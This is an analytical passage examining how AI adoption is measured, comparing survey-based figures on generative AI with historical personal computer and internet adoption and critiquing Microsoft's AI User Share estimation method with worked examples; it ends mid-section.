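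Adoption figures also depend on whether they count firms or workers. In an economy of ten firms, nine might have five employees each and not use AI, while the tenth has 155 employees, of whom 80 use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 40% of workers use it, and 78% of workers have an employer that uses it. All three figures are correct, and an article could call any of them "AI adoption".

The real American figures at the end of 2025 followed much the same pattern. Allen cites the Census survey, in which 18% of firms used AI; the Bick team's survey, in which 41% of workers did; and the Atlanta survey, in which firms that use AI employed 78% of the workforce. The 78% figure is weighted by each firm's number of employees. Allen thinks differences in units and samples probably explain most of the gap between the surveys.

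A later Census result makes that doubtful. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Bureau's survey by employment for November 2025 to January 2026, which raised the share from 18% to 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. The other 46 must come mainly from differences in the questions and in who answers them.

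Several things might explain the difference. Executives who are shown a list of seven technologies may recall uses that they would miss if asked a general question. About a tenth of the Census respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI, and when the Bureau tested its questions, it found that some of the people answering worked in accounts and were unfamiliar with the company's technical plans. Allen suggests that senior leaders may also feel pressure to say they are using AI. Staff sometimes use chatbots without telling their managers, which would lower the firm figures but not the worker ones. Allen doubts that this still accounts for much of the difference.

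The American and European results, 19.8% and 19.95%, are close partly by coincidence. Eurostat leaves out enterprises with fewer than ten employees, whereas about 57% of American firms have fewer than five. Poleg charts Census data to August 2026 in *AI adoption by firm size* and finds that use rises steadily with size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. Leaving the smallest firms out of the American sample would therefore raise its rate above Europe's, at least for those dates.

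The European definition of AI is also broad. Ireland's Central Statistics Office, whose 2025 result was 20.2%, lists facial recognition and autonomous robots among its examples of AI in *Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024, 13.5% of EU enterprises used some form of AI, but only 5.4% used it to generate written or spoken language, according to a Eurostat release that EU Reporter republished. So most of the EU firms counted as AI users that year either weren't using tools like ChatGPT or didn't report using them.

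Firms can be occasional users as well. The Census Bureau now asks about 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and customer service, and Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. Most leaders in the Atlanta survey reported that their firms had adopted AI, but the largest group of respondents, 35%, personally used it for up to an hour a week.

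## The claim that AI spread faster than the personal computer

How fast a technology spread depends on what counts as taking it up. When Bengio and colleagues write that AI "has been adopted faster than previous technologies like the personal computer", they rely on one of the loosest tests available: people count as users if they tell a survey team that they use AI at all. Spelled out, the argument is:

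1. The personal computer and generative AI each have a start date, when the first mass-market product came out.
2. Researchers measured the use of both in the same way, at the same number of years after the start date.
3. At that age, a larger share of people used AI.
4. The result comes from the United States, but it holds more widely.

The evidence that AI had a larger share than the personal computer is strong and has grown stronger since 2024. It is less clear that the measurements are comparable, and the survey behind them covers only one country.

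### The American survey

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the study that the safety report cites, uses data from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020. Bick and colleagues added questions about generative AI to the survey and pooled 5,014 responses from August 2024 with 5,329 from November.

The respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which isn't a random sample of Americans. Qualtrics, the company that runs the survey, invites people to match the country on age, sex, education and income, and removes anyone who answers too quickly. Bick and colleagues then weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of the labour force.

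The government survey also supplied the historical data. In October 1984 its interviewers began asking workers whether they directly used a computer for their job, and whether they used one at home. Forty years later Bick and colleagues copied the wording for their question about AI at work, then asked about use outside the job. They counted anyone who said yes to either question as a user. Before answering, respondents read a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney (an image generator) as examples, and said whether they had heard of it. About a quarter hadn't, and they skipped the questions about using it.

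For the personal computer, the clock starts in August 1981, when IBM released its PC. For the internet it starts in April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its own network and opened the way for commercial traffic. For generative AI it starts in November 2022, with ChatGPT. (Bick and colleagues disclose that they picked these dates partly by asking ChatGPT, and they print the prompt in an appendix.)

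In the pooled 2024 data, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI, about two years after its start date. The figure for computers was 20% in 1984, three years after the IBM PC's release. As Harvard Gazette (2024) noted, that was the earliest point the researchers could measure, so the share at two years is unknown, though it was presumably lower. The internet had reached 20% after two years.

People who join online panels may be keener on technology than other people, so the team checked its result against other surveys. A different online panel gave 40.7% in December 2024. The Pew Research Center, which samples from postal addresses and includes people without internet access, found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. Bick's team got 29% later that year. These two figures may be close only because two differences between the surveys cancelled out. Pew asked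 whether people had "ever used" ChatGPT, which should give a higher figure than asking about "use", but it asked at least six months earlier, which should give a lower one.

### The later figures

Bick and colleagues raised their estimate for 2024 long after the interviews had ended. The first version of their paper, from September 2024, reported 39% for August. By October 2025 they had revised the figure for late 2024 to 45%, and they kept that figure in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* when *Management Science* published it in 2026. The abstracts give no reason for the change. A new way of weighting the answers could explain it, but that is a guess. The researchers' choices after the interviews moved the result by about five points, which is small compared with the gap between AI and the PC but not compared with the changes from one quarter to the next.

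The team now publishes a quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, which rises from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Users became a majority in the spring of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT came out. In November 2025, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put the rise over the previous twelve months at ten percentage points. Growth has not obviously slowed since then, and the latest quarter added nearly four points.

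| Years after start date | Generative AI | Personal computer | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% (40% as first published) | No data | 20% |
| 3 | 56% | 20% | Between 20% and 60% |
| 3.5 | 62% | No data | Between 20% and 60% |
| 7 | Still to come | No data | 60% |
| 22 | Still to come | 70% | About 90% |

At three years, AI's lead over the personal computer is 36 points. Bick and colleagues had only the 2024 figures when they first compared the two, so they matched AI at two years with the PC at three, which favoured the PC.

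Nearly all of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work. In the February 2025 version of the paper, Bick and colleagues found that 27% of workers used AI for their job after two years, compared with 25% who had used a computer for theirs after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%. This matters because the safety report makes its comparison in a section on labour markets. In October 2025, about a month before the report's evidence cut-off, Bick and colleagues still described adoption at work as only "as fast as" that of the PC.

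That near tie has since become a clear lead for AI. Allen's figure for November 2025, exactly three years after ChatGPT's release, is 41% of workers, compared with 25% for the computer at the same age. In the journal version of their paper, Bick and colleagues changed their description of AI's spread at work from "as fast as" the computer's to "faster than" it.

### Stanford's "nearly 53%"

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) also states in its introduction that generative AI reached "nearly 53% population-level adoption within three years", faster than the personal computer or the internet. The introduction doesn't specify which population. A reader could easily assume that the figure covers the whole world, especially since the introduction also discusses governments and public opinion around the world.

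It is in fact the population of Bick's survey, Americans aged 18 to 64. A footnote to the chart in the economics chapter gives the team's tracker as the source and explains that Stanford pooled the survey waves by year. The quarterly series allows a check. For 2025 the average is

(48.0% + 51.9% + 54.5% + 55.9%) ÷ 4 = 52.6%

which is "nearly 53%". So the number is an average over 2025, and the share three years after ChatGPT's release was about 56%. Stanford slightly understated its own case.

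The list of main findings has a more serious problem. Stanford HAI gives the 53% there, again without naming a country, and says in the next sentence that the United States ranks 24th in the world at 28.3%. Both figures describe Americans, but the lower one comes from Microsoft's usage data, which analysts collect and adjust quite differently. A reader who assumes 53% is a global average would conclude that Americans use AI about half as much as the rest of the world.

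### Moving the start dates

The comparison depends on the launch date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues date the personal computer from the IBM PC in 1981, but the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 all went on sale in 1977. Counting from 1977 would make 1984 year seven for the personal computer instead of year three, so its 20% adoption that year would look slower still. Bick and colleagues mention this in a footnote and justify 1981 on the ground that the IBM PC was the first computer to sell more than a million units. Their choice was cautious because the later date makes the personal computer's spread look faster, which narrows AI's lead.

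The best test of the claim is to move AI's start date earlier. Starting with Midjourney, one of the survey's own examples, makes little difference because it opened to the public only a few months before ChatGPT. Earlier options are 2020, the year of OpenAI's GPT-3, the text generator that preceded ChatGPT, and 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying nearly all of today's language models. Drawing straight lines between the points that Bick and colleagues report gives rough figures for the older technologies at the matching ages.

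| AI's clock starts with | AI's age in 2024 | AI | Personal computer at that age | Internet at that age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) | 2 years | 45% | No data | 20% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 4 years | 45% | About 23% | About 36% |
| The transformer (2017) | 7 years | 45% | About 31% | 60% |

AI leads the personal computer in every row. On these lines the PC took twelve or thirteen years to reach 45%, so the two would tie only if AI's count began in about 2012, when no product resembling ChatGPT existed. AI's lead over the internet depends more on the starting point. It shrinks to about nine percentage points if the count begins with GPT-3, or four with the 40% figure from the paper's early versions, and AI falls behind if the count begins with the transformer.

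Dating AI from 2017 is unfair because the transformer was a research design that the public couldn't use. A comparison that counts AI's research stage should also count the internet's, which goes back to the 1960s. GPT-3 is a harder case because some developers built products on it, but most people had never heard of it.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* addresses the same worry in a note. Dating AI from GPT-3 would add about two years to the time it took to reach 100 million users, which would still be faster than the historical trend. Dating it from language models in general would stretch its spread over several decades. Epoch AI rejects this option because models from before about 2020 were so much less useful than today's, which seems a good reason.

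### Similar questions, different things

The answers may not mean the same thing even though the AI survey copied the 1984 wording. The government asked about "a computer", not a personal computer, so an airline clerk who booked seats at a terminal connected to a mainframe could truthfully say yes. Airlines had used such terminals since long before the IBM PC came out in 1981. Some of the 25% of workers who used a computer in 1984 were therefore not using a personal computer. Because the figure overstates PC use, AI's lead at work is larger than it appears.

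Other differences make AI use look higher by comparison. The 1984 interviewers asked about using a computer at home, while Bick and colleagues ask about using AI anywhere outside the job, because people carry it on their phones. Students who use ChatGPT only at school therefore count as users, though students who used a computer only at school in 1984 did not. The team also dropped the word "directly" from the question about work, as the government did in later years, so someone whose assistant uses ChatGPT for them might now say yes, though I doubt that many do.

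The government didn't ask about internet use until 2001, year six, so Bick and colleagues take the earlier figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which estimates use from subscriber data. The ITU's figures cover people of all ages, and leaving out children and pensioners would probably raise the internet's 20% at year two. However, the ITU and government figures agree closely in the years when both exist.

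How often people used AI affects the comparison more than any of these factors. The 39.6% who used AI in 2024 include 7.3 percentage points who had not used it in the previous week. Excluding them leaves 32.3%, still well above the 20% for computers and for the internet. The share who used AI every day was 9.2%. The 1984 survey had no question about frequency, so there is no comparable daily figure for computers.

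### Cost and hours of use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have been the most forceful critics of the comparison with the PC. They object that it leaves out how many hours people use each technology and how much more a PC cost than access to a chatbot. They think AI may well have spread much more slowly than the PC, depending on the measure. Fortune (2024) featured Narayanan as a sceptic in October 2024, a month after the paper came out. The following year he and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change society gradually over decades, as electricity did. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, quotes their passage on the personal computer in full.

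The objection about cost is correct but limited. In 1981 a family that wanted a computer had to buy an expensive machine, while in 2022 anyone with a phone or laptop could use ChatGPT for free. In Bick's figures for the 1980s, 25% of workers used a computer at their job, where the employer paid for it, but only 5% of adults used one outside work. The second figure would surely have been much higher if computers had been free.

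But AI's low cost only explains why it spread faster than the personal computer. A free product still reached half of American adults in under three years. Bick and colleagues also name low cost as a likely reason for AI's rapid adoption outside work. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and so has an interest in the subject, attributes the speed to AI's usefulness, its ease of use and the fact that it runs on digital infrastructure people already have (Anthropic, 2025).

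Cost does matter when a reader uses the speed of adoption to infer how valuable AI is. Somebody who spent a large sum on a computer in 1984 must have expected a good deal from it, while somebody who typed a question into a free website may only have been curious. Bick and colleagues accept this too, and warn that similar rates of use at work needn't mean similar benefits. It is therefore fair to say that AI spread faster than the PC, but the claim that AI is already more valuable than the PC was at the same age would need other evidence.

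The objection about hours is harder to answer, because the 1984 question allowed only a yes or a no. A rough calculation shows what would have to be true. AI assisted 6.3% of all American work hours by the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT. A quarter of workers used a computer three years after the IBM PC. For computers to match AI's share of hours, those workers would have needed to spend

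6.3% ÷ 25% = 25%

of their working time at one, or ten hours in a 40-hour week. That isn't much. Bick and colleagues note that secretaries and other administrative staff took up computers early and used them often, which is why 30% of working women used one in 1984 and only 22% of men. A secretary who typed letters on a computer could get through ten hours by Tuesday. Others might have used one for half an hour to look up stock levels, and terminals connected to mainframes are in the total as well, so the calculation can't settle the matter. It does make Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion plausible for hours at work.

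Outside work, adults probably spent more total hours using AI than using home computers. When the technologies were roughly the same age, 34% of adults used AI and only 5% used a home computer, so the average home computer user would have needed to spend about seven times as many hours as the average AI user for the totals to match. Some teenagers surely used home computers that much, but they were too young for the survey.

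*AI as Normal Technology* put AI's share of work hours at 0.5% to 3.5%, using the August 2024 data. The range has since risen to 1% to 5% in the paper's February 2025 version and 1% to 7% in the journal version. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because they object that the headline comparison leaves out hours. But as of late 2026, their figure is the oldest of several estimates.

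### Smartphones, apps and household technologies

A different reply is that the personal computer is the wrong comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI has more in common with social media, search engines and smartphones, which all took off in years rather than decades. But if those are the fair comparisons, spreading faster than the PC proves little, and AI's lead over them might be much smaller or nonexistent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that surveys of adults leave out business use and probably miss the heaviest users. This is only partly true of Bick's survey, which asks workers about their jobs and includes AI embedded in products such as Microsoft Copilot, but leaves out software that calls on AI without a person using it.

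Bick and colleagues have no matching data for smartphones or social media, so comparisons with them usually rest on companies' user counts. In the most famous comparison, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, while Instagram, Spotify and Netflix took far longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, criticises that chart. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, so they were bound to start slowly. Spotify at first admitted people only by invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription for a small catalogue. ChatGPT faced none of these obstacles. A few apps also grew as fast or faster, including the game Pokémon Go and Meta's Threads, which turned out to be "something of a dud". User numbers from the first two months measure how many people are willing to try a widely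 discussed product.

They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to get from 100 million users to 200 million, so growth slowed once curious people had tried it. This was a good argument about 2023, but it doesn't fit the growth that followed. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT went from 110 million users in January 2024 to 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025. (The January figure is below 200 million, probably because one count is weekly and the other monthly.) By the time the guide came out, OpenAI was reporting 700 million weekly users.

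Epoch AI has also compared ChatGPT with a century of household technologies. This is a better test than a comparison with the PC alone because it accounts for the tendency of newer inventions to spread faster. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American homes, and the telephone took about six. Among technologies that reached 70%, the time taken fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 suggests that an ordinary new technology might reach 10% of households after about 8 years, 30% after 10.5 and 50% after 12.

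Weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans in just under two years. Epoch AI says it reached 30% about six months later, which looks too early. Elsewhere, the same article attributes 15.7% of ChatGPT's web traffic to Americans, and 15.7% of the 500 million users in April 2025 would be about 79 million people, or 23% of the US population. But even if ChatGPT reached 30% a few months later than Epoch AI says, it did so many years ahead of the trend, and Bick's survey shows AI of all kinds passing 50% in less than a quarter of the expected time.

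The comparison has weaknesses that Epoch AI mostly acknowledges. The trend line counts households, while the ChatGPT figures count people. Most of the older technologies were appliances that a family had to buy, so the objection about cost applies to them as much as to the PC. The line also includes only technologies that eventually reached 70% of homes, which excludes the internet because the data stop in 2005, before it reached that level.

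### Beyond the United States

Bick's survey does not support the worldwide version of the claim on the report's Key developments page, but for the personal computer that version is almost certainly true. In 1984 the United States had roughly 145 million people aged 18 to 64, and 20% of them, or about 29 million, used computers. Even if the rest of the world had nine times as many users, the total would have been 290 million, or about a tenth of the world's adults at the time, and the real number was far lower. By OpenAI's estimate, ChatGPT alone had reached about a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025, less than three years after its release.

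The speeds at which AI and the internet spread would be closer than those of AI and the personal computer. They could be compared worldwide as well as in the United States, because the International Telecommunication Union has published internet figures for both since 1995.

A worldwide average also doesn't show what happened in each country. AI could spread quickly in America because Americans already had the phones, laptops and connections to run it. Where many people lack these, a new user still faces some of the costs that slowed the spread of the PC, and the argument from free access is much weaker. The wording in the report's Introduction, "in some places", fits the evidence better than the wording on the Key developments page.

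### The dispute over how fast deployment goes

The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists Narayanan as a Senior Adviser and Kapoor as a member of the Writing Group, and it cites both sides of the argument over how fast AI will be deployed. Both men had criticised the comparison with the personal computer in print, but neither role gave them a veto over the wording, so the summary could still include it.

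The two men's wider argument depends on separating steps that are often grouped together as "adoption". Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, list four: new methods and capabilities, products that use them, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation. A language model belongs to the first step and an AI code editor to the second. People building simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Adaptation happens when habits, organisations and sometimes laws change to make full use of the technology, which they think takes decades. Bick's survey measures something close to early adoption, so rapid growth in that measure doesn't contradict their argument.

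The guide says that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most may never use it. The guide's best example is "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these first appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. AI use in medicine also grew slowly. In 2024, 12% of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

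However, Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use of thinking models jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5, which decides for the user when to think. Users had ignored the feature when they had to pick it from a menu, and GPT-5 removed that step for everybody at once. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as evidence that building good products matters more than building stronger models. It is also a case where adoption didn't have to wait for users to learn something new.

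They concede that AI tools have probably spread "slightly faster" than past technologies because the tools arrive all at once. Past technologies arrived gradually, with prices falling and quality rising over years, and people got used to them along the way. The spread of AI feels dramatically faster because people keep having to decide whether to use the latest tool.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that institutions may be slow to absorb AI, but argues that slow adoption by hospitals, for example, is mainly evidence about hospitals rather than about AI. The essay's evidence that habits can change quickly comes from software, where some companies now write very little code by hand and AI has written about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Software is an easy case, since programmers were already at a computer all day and many work for the companies selling the AI. But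 it is an example of adaptation in Narayanan's sense, a change in how the work gets done, and it took about three years.

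## How the share of a country's population using AI is estimated

Bick's team could measure the spread of AI in America by asking Americans. Nobody has put the same questions to people in 147 economies, so for the world map in section 2.3.1 Bengio and colleagues used an estimate that Microsoft builds from its own software's records. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method. All five researchers belong to Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. They call their measure the AI User Share, meaning the percentage of a country's 15-to-64-year-olds who actively use AI tools. Their formula is

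AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

Microsoft's records show how many of its own users use AI. The rest of the formula extends that result to people with other kinds of computer ("computer" here includes tablets), people with only a phone, and people with neither.

### The steps, with an invented country

Take a country with 20 million people of working age.

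Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data unless their users opt out. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) quotes Microsoft's figure of over 1 billion devices. The researchers can tell from these records who visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. They mention no minimum number of visits, so one visit is apparently enough to count as a user.

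The estimate excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of total computer use in a month. This filter is meant to leave out people who barely use their Windows machine and may do everything on another device. It raises the estimated share of AI users. Suppose a country has 1,000 Windows users in the records. Of the 700 who meet the 90-minute minimum, 182 use AI. Of the other 300, only 15 do. The share of AI users is 19.7% with everyone included and 26% with the filter.

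Next comes a correction for people who opt out. If the share of users who send data is below the world average, Misra and colleagues mix the country's figure with the global one. Say 40% of users in the invented country send data, against 50% worldwide. Its own figure then gets a weight of 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, and the global figure gets the other 20%. If 21% of Microsoft users worldwide use AI, the result is

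26% × 0.8 + 21% × 0.2 = 25%

The researchers then estimate how many people have a computer. Microsoft counts 4 million active Windows devices in the country. StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic, puts Windows at 80% of computers there, which implies 5 million computers in all, or 0.25 per working-age person. The researchers don't use the 0.25 as it stands, because in rich countries the ratio can exceed 1. They rescale it so that the country with the fewest computers per person gets 10%, and a country at the 90th percentile (ahead of nine in ten others) gets 100%. If those two countries have 0.05 and 0.85 computers per person, the invented country gets

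(0.25 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05) × 0.9 + 0.1 = 32.5%

So the method treats 32.5% of people as having a computer, although there are only 25 computers for every 100 people. If the 90th percentile had been 1.25, the estimate would have been exactly 25%. Misra and colleagues don't give the values they used for either reference point.

Multiplying 25% by 32.5% gives 8.1% of working-age people using AI on a computer. For phones, the researchers assume that AI use follows web traffic in general. If phones in this country generate 1.5 times as much traffic as computers, then 1.5 times as many people use AI on a phone, or 12.2%. Some people do both, and the researchers assume that the two habits are independent, so that the overlap is 8.1% of 12.2%, or 1%. The final estimate is

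8.1% + 12.2% − 1.0% = 19.3%

which is about 3.9 million people.

### What happens when the phone assumption changes

More than half of that 19.3% are people who use AI only on a phone. Microsoft estimated their number from the traffic ratio, without observing any of them. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind this step are "difficult to validate".

| Assumption | Use AI on a phone | Use AI at all | People |
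|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's method | 12.2% | 19.3% | 3.9 million |
| Half as many phone users as the traffic suggests | 6.1% | 13.7% | 2.7 million |
| Twice as many phone users as the traffic suggests | 24.4% | 30.5% | 6.1 million |
| As many as the traffic suggests, including everyone who uses AI on a computer | 12.2% | 12.2% | 2.4 million |

The same Windows data can therefore give an estimate anywhere from 12% to 31% for the country. The last row changes only the overlap between computer and phone users. People who use ChatGPT on a computer are surely more likely than others to have it on their phone too, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make their estimate slightly too high. In the extreme case, the estimate would be almost 60% too high, though the actual error is presumably somewhere in between.

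Traffic is also an imperfect measure of how many people use phones or laptops, since one person may use both and view three times as many web pages on the phone.

The method can underestimate AI use in countries where most people go online by phone. If a country's ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Misra and colleagues replace it with the regional average. Suppose that average is 1.5. With the other numbers unchanged, a country with a ratio of 2.6 keeps its own ratio and gets an estimate of 27.5%. A country with a ratio of 3 is over the limit, so its ratio is replaced with 1.5 and its estimate is 19.3%, about eight percentage points lower even though it relies more on phones. The rule guards against abnormal traffic data, but it can also discard accurate ratios from countries where hardly anyone owns a computer.

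### Countries where Microsoft sees little

Where Windows machines are scarce, the few people who have one are probably unusual. They may be office workers or students, but the method applies their habits to the whole population. The rescaling also sets computer access at 10% in the country with the fewest computers, so if that country really had two computers per 100 people, the method would overstate its access fivefold. The researchers added this floor because the results for such countries looked unrealistically low without it. That may be right, but the lowest rates on the map then depend partly on a judgement about what is realistic.

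For 36 of the 147 economies, 29 of them in sub-Saharan Africa, there is no national estimate at all. Their populations were too small or their data too thin, so Misra and colleagues pooled them with neighbours and gave each the regional average. The paper's appendix also divides every country's rate by its share of people online, and for Uganda, which has the East African average, the answer is that 66% of internet users use AI. That would be more than in Singapore. Either the regional average is too high for Uganda or the internet figure is too low. (The researchers leave such countries out of their own analysis of people online.)

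Internet access doesn't appear in the formula, although Microsoft's later reports list it among the adjustments. It may affect the estimate indirectly, since a computer has to go online to send its data. Someone who uses only a phone sends no such data.

Elsewhere the trouble is which services and people Microsoft can see:

- Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited in Russia, Iran and, in part, China. Their list of services includes DeepSeek and the chatbots of Baidu and Alibaba, but not ByteDance's Doubao. A Chinese office worker who uses only Doubao counts as a non-user.
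- The list has Meta AI's website but no messaging app. Somebody who asks Meta's assistant questions inside WhatsApp all day doesn't count either, and the traffic ratio can't put that right, because it multiplies the use of the listed services.
- In parts of Europe most users opt out of sending data. The method then pulls their rates towards the global average, which lowers the estimate for any country where AI use is above average.

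The first set of figures is labelled June 2025 or the first half of 2025, but most of the figures pool data going back to late 2024. This hardly matters for a country with steady use, but China's rate more than doubled after DeepSeek's launch in January 2025. The paper therefore reports China's rate as 15.4% in the main table and as 20%, or more than 195 million people, in a chart of three-month averages.

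### How Microsoft checked the results

Misra and colleagues compare their ranking with others. Their top five countries all appear in the top 20 of several AI indices, such as Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. But a government can be ready for AI while few of its citizens use it. A World Bank ranking by ChatGPT visits per internet user is a closer comparison. It agrees with theirs on some leading countries, including Singapore and Canada, but differs sharply for very small countries.

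They also found that Google searches for "ChatGPT" were relatively common in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama, and they take this as support for their finding that people online in developing countries are keen on AI. In their table, though, 12% of people online in Sri Lanka and 16% in Peru use AI, both below the average of about 20% for the countries with national estimates. Their link to the search data covers a single day.

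All of these checks compare countries' positions or relative interest, so a method that halved every country's rate would still pass them. Checking the level of the rates requires an independent count of AI users in at least one country. Outsiders also can't rerun the first step, because Microsoft publishes the country rates but not the underlying records.

### The United States: 28% or 55%

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 28.3% of the working-age population in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025. Bick's independent survey found 54.5% in August of that year and 55.9% in November. Bengio and colleagues place the two sources in neighbouring charts in section 2.3.1. The survey appears in the comparison with the PC, and Microsoft's estimate appears in the map, which uses the previous round's US figure of 26.3%.

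| Period | Microsoft, ages 15 to 64 | Bick's survey, ages 18 to 64 | Survey ÷ Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 50.0% | 1.90 |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 55.2% | 1.95 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | About 58% | 1.85 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | 61.8% | 1.87 |

The survey figures for the half-years are averages of two quarters.

Age explains very little of the difference. Americans aged 15 to 17 make up about 6% of Microsoft's working-age population. Even if none of them used AI, leaving them out would raise Microsoft's US estimate only from 28.3% to about 30%, and many teenagers do use ChatGPT.

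Frequency of use explains more of the gap. The survey question has no time limit, so it also counts people who use AI only every few months, whom Microsoft's records would miss in most months. But Bick and colleagues found that 39.6% of respondents used AI in 2024, and 32.3% had used it in the past week. If the same proportion of users were weekly users in August 2025, about 44% of respondents used AI weekly. A monthly figure should be higher than 44%, but Microsoft's is 16 points lower.

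The rest of the gap between the survey's figure and Microsoft's must come from what each source measures and from who answers the survey. Respondents can count AI built into other products, or a chatbot that isn't on Microsoft's list. Microsoft also assumes that Mac and phone users behave like Windows users, which is doubtful in the US, where many students have Macs and young people use AI most.

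Undercounted phone use alone could explain the gap between Microsoft's 28.3% and the 54.5% figure. If American web traffic were split evenly between phones and computers, Microsoft's figure would mean that 15.3% of working-age Americans used AI on a computer and 15.3% on a phone, with people who used both counted once. To reach 54.5% with the computer share unchanged, 46% would have to use AI on a phone, three times as many as the method assumes. That is a lot, but chatbots have popular apps, and a ratio based on website visits is a poor guide to app use.

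The survey's figure could instead be too high, if the members of its online panel are keener on AI than other people. But in Epoch AI's poll of registered voters, which included pensioners, about 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week. The previous section's rough estimate from web traffic gave ChatGPT about 79 million American users in April 2025, while Microsoft's 26.3% works out at about 58 million for all 19 services together. These figures don't prove that 55% is right, but they make 28% look too low, perhaps by a lot.

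The two sources agree much better on growth. Microsoft reports that the number of American users grew by 25% between October 2024 and the end of 2025. Bick's estimate of the share rose by between 22% and 25% over about the same time, depending on whether one starts from the August or the November survey. The ratio in the table hardly changes. So Microsoft's measure seems to follow changes in American use quite well, though it misses nearly half of the users the survey finds.

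Microsoft uses the figure to rank the United States 24th in the world for late 2025, and concludes that leading in AI technology doesn't by itself lead to broad adoption. A rate of 55% would put the country third. Other countries' rates may also be too low, so the true rank is unknown. A method that might be off by a factor of two can't support much of an argument about the difference between 24th place and 15th.

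### The county figures

In May 2026 Microsoft extended the measure to American counties. Many counties have too few users to measure directly, so *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model. The model relies on a county's own records where these are plentiful. Where they are sparse, it also uses data from neighbouring counties, the rest of the state, and places with a similar age mix and population density. The estimate for a New Mexico county of 635 people is based almost entirely on data from other places.

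The differences between counties are plausible. Use averages 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones, and most of the counties with the highest use have a large share of 18-to-24-year-olds, often because of a university. But the county figures can't settle the disagreement over the national rate, because in one of the last steps the researchers multiply them all by a common factor to make their average match Microsoft's national estimate. If that estimate should be twice as high, so should every county figure, and the averages would be about 66% in metropolitan counties and 32% in rural ones.

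The researchers tested their model by removing one state at a time and predicting its counties from the others. For large counties, the predictions came within two percentage points of the full model's on average. This shows only that the model's estimates are consistent with each other, and the researchers point out that no independent county data exist to check them against. They also acknowledge that Microsoft's users may differ from the general population in ways their adjustments can't fully correct.

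They cite Bick's original paper to support their findings, because it also found that AI use at work was concentrated in professional and office jobs. They don't mention that its estimate of the national rate of AI use is far higher than theirs.

### Later releases

Microsoft has updated the country figures three times since the paper that Bengio and colleagues cite. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), published in May, raised the world figure from 16.3% to 17.8%. The second-quarter release came out on 21 September. It put the world rate at 18.8%, according to InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency.

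News coverage has introduced a few errors. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the latest rise as 1%, but it was one percentage point, or nearly 6% of the earlier rate. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) wrongly describes the measure as the number of people who use AI daily. The "stalls" in its headline can only refer to the US ranking, which stayed at 21st, because the US rate rose from 31.3% to 33.0%, faster than the world's.

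The method has apparently stayed the same. The January and May releases both refer readers to the November 2025 paper, and both give a world rate of 15.1% for the first half of 2025. The reporting period, however, has changed from half a year to a quarter. This probably makes little difference, because the published rates are likely to be averages of monthly rates. The 90-minute filter is applied by the month, and the May release plots a three-month average for Japan. But Microsoft defines a user as someone who has used a generative AI product "during the reported period". If that is taken literally, a shorter period should include fewer occasional users, and the published rates would understate the rise in early 2026.

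### Checking the world total

The world has about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64. Multiplying that by Microsoft's rates gives a total number of users that can be compared with OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users.

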